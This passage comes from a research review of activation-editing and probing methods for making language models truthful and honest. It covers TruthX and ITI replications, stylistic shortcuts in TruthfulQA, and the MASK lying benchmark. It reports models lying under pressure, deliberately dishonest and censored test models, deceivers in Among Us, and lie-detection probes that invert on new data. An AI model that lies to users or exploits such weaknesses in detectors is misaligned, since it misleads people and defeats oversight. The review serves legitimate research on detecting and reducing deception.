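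Wang and colleagues used the same base model as the original paper, but a different judge and prompt. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 models that earlier papers used as judges, so they asked GPT-4 to compare each answer with TruthfulQA's reference answers. They wrote their own prompt, which asks for concise answers. The unedited model's True\*Info was 13 points higher than in the original paper, which left less room for improvement.

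A new judge can't explain the missing MC1 gain, because MC1 depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the options. The prompt and the editing strength might each explain some of it. Zhang and colleagues used a much stronger edit for multiple choice than for written answers, and Wang and colleagues do not state which strength they used.

Wang and colleagues trained their own method on 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 409. They also do not state which half of TruthfulQA their copy of TruthX was trained on. If it was trained on some of the test questions, its scores would probably be too high, which would make its weak result more striking.

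The test is good evidence that the size of TruthX's original gains depends on the set-up. A method that reliably made this model more truthful should have kept more of its advantage under a different prompt. But calling this a failed replication would be too strong, because Wang and colleagues ran a released version of TruthX under new conditions, and they point out that no training code was available for building other versions.

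Zhan and colleagues almost certainly copied their TruthX scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat from Wang and colleagues, so the scores are not a second confirmation. The MC1 score (31.54%) and the MC2 score are identical in both papers. But Zhan and colleagues compared them with a different baseline. They measured the unedited model's MC1 score at 28.52%, which makes TruthX look three points better than no editing, when in Wang and colleagues' test it was half a point worse.

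Liao and colleagues' separate results reverse the order of the methods for written answers. Their own method scored 85.1% on True\*Info and Truth Forest scored 73.2%, both ahead of ITI and TruthX. Few-shot prompting, at 66.4%, also did slightly better than TruthX. On MC1, TruthX kept a small lead over ITI and Truth Forest. Liao and colleagues do not explain how they obtained TruthX for a model that Zhang and colleagues had not tested. If they had to rebuild the training procedure, their version of TruthX may have been weaker, which could account for some of the difference.

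Both groups, like Zhang and colleagues, also have an interest in the outcome, since each was presenting a new method that came first in its own table. No neutral group tested TruthX in the studies discussed here.

Wang and colleagues also criticize TruthX and its predecessors for assuming that one direction can correct the model's answer to every question. They plotted the difference between the activations for a true and a false answer to each question, and many of these differences pointed away from the average. But the two answers differ in wording as well as in truth, so some of the scatter must come from the wording, which weakens this evidence. The criticism also applies more to ITI than to TruthX, whose shift already varies with the activation.

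### Later tests of ITI

Researchers have tested ITI far more often than TruthX, with mixed results. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tuned ITI as a baseline for their own method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. ITI raised True\*Info from 46.22% to 53.24% on Llama-3-8B and from 53.17% to 57.01% on Qwen-2.5-14B, but lowered it by one or two points on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B.

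Zhan and colleagues found a much larger failure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI reduced MC1 from 40.21% to 24.48%. They suggest the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. The choice of heads seems to matter a great deal, since MC1 rose to 44.43% when they kept ITI's way of computing the shift but selected the heads with their own method.

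*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested ITI, but not TruthX, under stricter conditions, and Sun had no editing method of this kind to promote. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 59 answers that were both true and informative without editing and 56 with ITI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sun reimplemented ITI and tried strengths only up to 5, whereas Li and colleagues had found the best results at 15 to 20. If the two scales are the same, Sun's edits may have been too weak to show what ITI can do.

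The study is more useful for showing how much the results depend on the questions and judge used. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its answer, gained 12 points on the first 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817. The choice of judge had an even larger effect. One trained add-on that adjusts the model's token choices raised the score by one point according to one judge and lowered it by 21 according to another.

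Scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat vary just as widely between papers. The unedited model has a True\*Info score of 31.90% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 44.56% in Wang and colleagues', and 1.75% in Zhan and colleagues'. The last score is so low because their judge, GPT-5 mini, rated only about 5% of the model's answers as informative. True\*Info scores from different papers therefore can't be compared, even for the same model.

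Sun also found that a simple prompt could help more than any of the edits. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering raised the share of true and informative answers from 61% to 73% on 200 questions. But on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same prompt barely changed the TruthfulQA score.

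## Do the edits reach truth, honesty or only a way of answering?

TruthX could raise a model's TruthfulQA score in several ways. The edit might act on a representation of truth, or it might make the model's answers match its internal estimate of what is true. It might also change only how the model answers, for example by making it deny whatever a question implies, which is often correct on a benchmark about misconceptions.

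### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that two simple rules were enough to answer most of the original multiple-choice questions with the question hidden. One rule removes any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. If one option is that Jesus turned water into wine and another is that water can be turned into wine, the first cannot be the only right answer. The other rule picks the odd one out, because the false options often paraphrase each other. On a sample of 256 questions, applying whichever rule left fewer options and guessing among them would score 79.6% in theory, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. When a language model applied the rules, it scored 66.6%.

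In response, TruthfulQA added a version with one true and one false option per question, so neither rule works. Its update reports that nearly all models did better on the new version, and infers that models had not been exploiting the extra options and that earlier results were probably valid. This is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five or six. A model could have used the shortcuts on the old version and still done better on the new one.

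A better reason to think that these rules did not inflate MC1 scores in the papers on activation editing is that both rules require comparing the options to find the odd one out, whereas MC1 scores each option separately.

Methods that train on the benchmark's answers face a different risk, that they may learn the style of true answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well style alone separates true from false answers in the two-option version. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including its length, hedging and number of negations, but not the question. It labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations mattered most, and without it the classifier's accuracy fell to 62.5%. In their data, 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones.

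Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, found a similar leak using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarize a text. A classifier trained on them ranked a random true answer above a random false one about 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.731). Marín attributes this to the true answers being longer and more hedged, but the paper does not test those features separately. Namjoo and colleagues did, and removing either length or hedging lowered their classifier's score by less than one percentage point.

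A language model can learn even more from the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the questions, showing it only the two options. It then chose the true option for 83% of the other half. Style accounts for only part of this, because many options are full sentences that a model could recognize as true or false without seeing the question. Negation is also partly a matter of content. As Namjoo and colleagues point out, a negative answer is often the appropriate reply to a question about a misconception.

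Namjoo and colleagues tested what classifiers learn from TruthfulQA by writing 131 questions with the cues reversed. The false answer has the opening negation, hedging or extra length, and the true answer is a plain assertion. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA chose the true answer 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When they trained it on 476 TruthfulQA pairs, selected so that the six features barely separate true from false, its score rose to 45.0%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the misconceptions themselves, but the improvement shows that the first classifier relied partly on the cues.

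### Does TruthX avoid these shortcuts?

TruthX trains only on tokens that appear in both the true and false answers, which partly guards against learning differences in wording. This excludes the activation for a "No" that appears only in the true answer, but the activations of later tokens can still reflect that "No". An encoder could therefore reduce the contrastive loss by detecting an earlier negation, without detecting truth.

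The rule helps TruthX's score, since training on all tokens gave a much lower MC1. But a better score on the same benchmark cannot show whether the edit relies on truth or on negation. A tendency to deny things would raise MC1 and also make more of the model's written answers true, because the questions invite answers based on false beliefs.

The near-absence of gains on TriviaQA and FACTOR fits this explanation, but a model may also get trivia questions wrong because it never learned the answers, in which case even an edit that acted on truth itself could not help. A better test would be to train TruthX on the 476 balanced pairs and apply it to the questions with reversed cues. None of the studies discussed here did this.

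### Truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. A false answer may come from ignorance or dishonesty, and a dishonest model can also be right by accident. TruthfulQA scores do not separate ignorance from dishonesty.

Zou and colleagues argue that low MC1 scores come largely from dishonesty, meaning that the model often knowingly gives an answer that departs from its own concept of truth. The 70B Llama-2-Chat model scored 29.9% on MC1, but picking the option that looked most truthful in its activations scored 65.9% to 69.8%. They also suggest that larger models may be less honest. When the models rated how truthful each option was, accuracy rose with size and reached 59.2% for the 70B model, while the standard MC1 scores showed no such trend.

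This argument treats a probability as an assertion. A model may give a myth a high probability simply because people often repeat it, without trying to mislead anyone. The ratings support this reply. When asked directly, the 70B model favoured the right option more often than not, which would be odd if it were trying to hide the truth.

Four of the same researchers later used a stricter definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. The paper notes that work such as TruthfulQA does not usually measure whether a model knowingly says something false to deceive.

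### Honesty under pressure

MASK tests for lying by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Three other prompts contain neutral questions about the same fact, and two more indirect questions are added if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. MASK relies on its scenarios to supply the intent to mislead and does not check for it separately.

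Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lying rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. These were leading models in early 2025, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that reported scores exist for only a few newer ones.

Ren and colleagues also tested LoRRA, the version of representation engineering that trains adapters to reproduce an edit. It raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and 13.1 on Llama-2-13B. A system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, so LoRRA did better than the prompt only on the larger model. They conclude that neither method was enough to prevent lying.

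These gains cannot come from the style of TruthfulQA's answers, so they are better evidence about honesty than a gain in MC1. But MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, and an evasive answer does not count as a lie. An edit could therefore raise the score by making the model evasive, much as answering "I have no comment" raises the truth score on TruthfulQA. None of the work discussed here reports a MASK result for TruthX.

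### Later tests of honesty steering

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) achieved larger gains in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 50 scenarios in which it had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations during the two kinds of answer and took the editing direction from that classifier.

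Their two new methods edit a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moves the activation to a fixed position on the honest side. The other mirrors it across the boundary, so activations close to the boundary move very little. The table shows the results on Llama-3.3-70B, including figures from the group's blog post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

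| Test | Unedited (%) | Fixed position (%) | Mirrored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |
| Among Us games lost by the edited deceivers | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| Rate at which a judge prefers its ordinary answers to the unedited model's | 50 | about 9 | about 42 |

In the last row, the edit with the best honesty scores severely damaged ordinary answers. Herbster and colleagues explain that many activations for neutral text fall near or below the honesty boundary on this model, so the edit needlessly moves them a long way. This damage also makes it harder to interpret the result for Among Us, a game in which a few players win by deceiving the others. Edited deceivers might lose because they have become honest or because they play badly. The mirrored edit gives stronger evidence, since it still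 raised their losses to 80% and did much less harm to other answers.

The direction used in the MASK result might also represent obedience to instructions about whether to be honest, more than honesty in general. The training scenarios contrast an instruction to be honest with an instruction to deflect, and many MASK prompts also push the model towards a lie. The second row of the table is some evidence against this, because the direction from the original model still worked after fine-tuning had made the model less honest.

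Other tests were less favourable. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty methods that covered 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Herbster and colleagues report that steering cut dishonesty by about 15% in that study and that fine-tuning worked better. They report a cut of about 60% for their own method on MASK, and attribute much of the difference to their choice of training examples and layer.

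*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to draw out knowledge from Qwen3 models that their developer had trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge. Activation steering drew it out less reliably than putting example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on general honesty data or removing the usual chat format.

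Tests on models trained to lie also depend on whether those models believe the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that many existing test models do not verifiably meet this condition, which makes both successes and failures of lie detectors hard to interpret. The accompanying post gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, but it may have changed its belief or learned the sentence as a reflex. The same problem affects tests of editing, because an edit cannot make a model report a belief it no longer has.

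### Is there a general direction for truth?

Li and colleagues trained a probe on an attention head, then trained a second probe at right angles to the first. The second probe still classified TruthfulQA answers better than chance, so they concluded that truth occupies a subspace spanned by several directions rather than a single direction. But true and false answers in TruthfulQA also differ in negation and other features, so the second probe may have picked up one of those.

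Fabien Roger found many more such directions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 analysis of contrast-consistent search (CCS). For most datasets, he found more than 20 probes at right angles to one another that were about as accurate as the CCS probe. An accurate CCS probe is therefore not evidence that the method has found the one direction the model uses for truth.

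A more basic criticism of CCS is that a probe can minimize its loss perfectly without any information about which answers are correct. The probe can instead detect any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller one is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too.

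Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) and showed that it can happen in practice. They added one of two random words, "banana" or "shed", to each prompt, and CCS often found a probe that detected which word was present instead of which answer was correct. Labelled examples reduce this problem because the probe has to match the labels, but it can still use any feature that correlates with them.

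Causal tests provide better evidence. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations along a truth direction while it processed simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. The shift could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They also checked whether the direction merely tracked how probable the text was, and found that probability could not explain their results. However, their statements were short and unambiguous, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the longer answers in TruthfulQA.

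In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on more than 40 datasets. It was about 70% accurate on kinds of task that were not in its training data. Adding more varied datasets helped much more than adding examples from the same ones. This suggests that models have some signal for truth that different tasks share, and that a probe trained on one dataset mixes this signal with features particular to that dataset. TruthX may have this problem, because it takes its direction from TruthfulQA alone.

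The reading results from Zou and colleagues also suggest a shared signal. They took a direction from school science questions, so it could not have been fitted to the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, yet it worked well on that benchmark.

Evidence from models that deceive is mixed. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probes could detect false statements by the censored Qwen3 models on unrelated political topics. But EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, reports that all five linear probes tested gave significantly inverted results on at least one dataset unlike their training data, tending to rate lies as more honest than true statements. Where a direction is inverted, an edit that uses it could push the model towards falsehoods.
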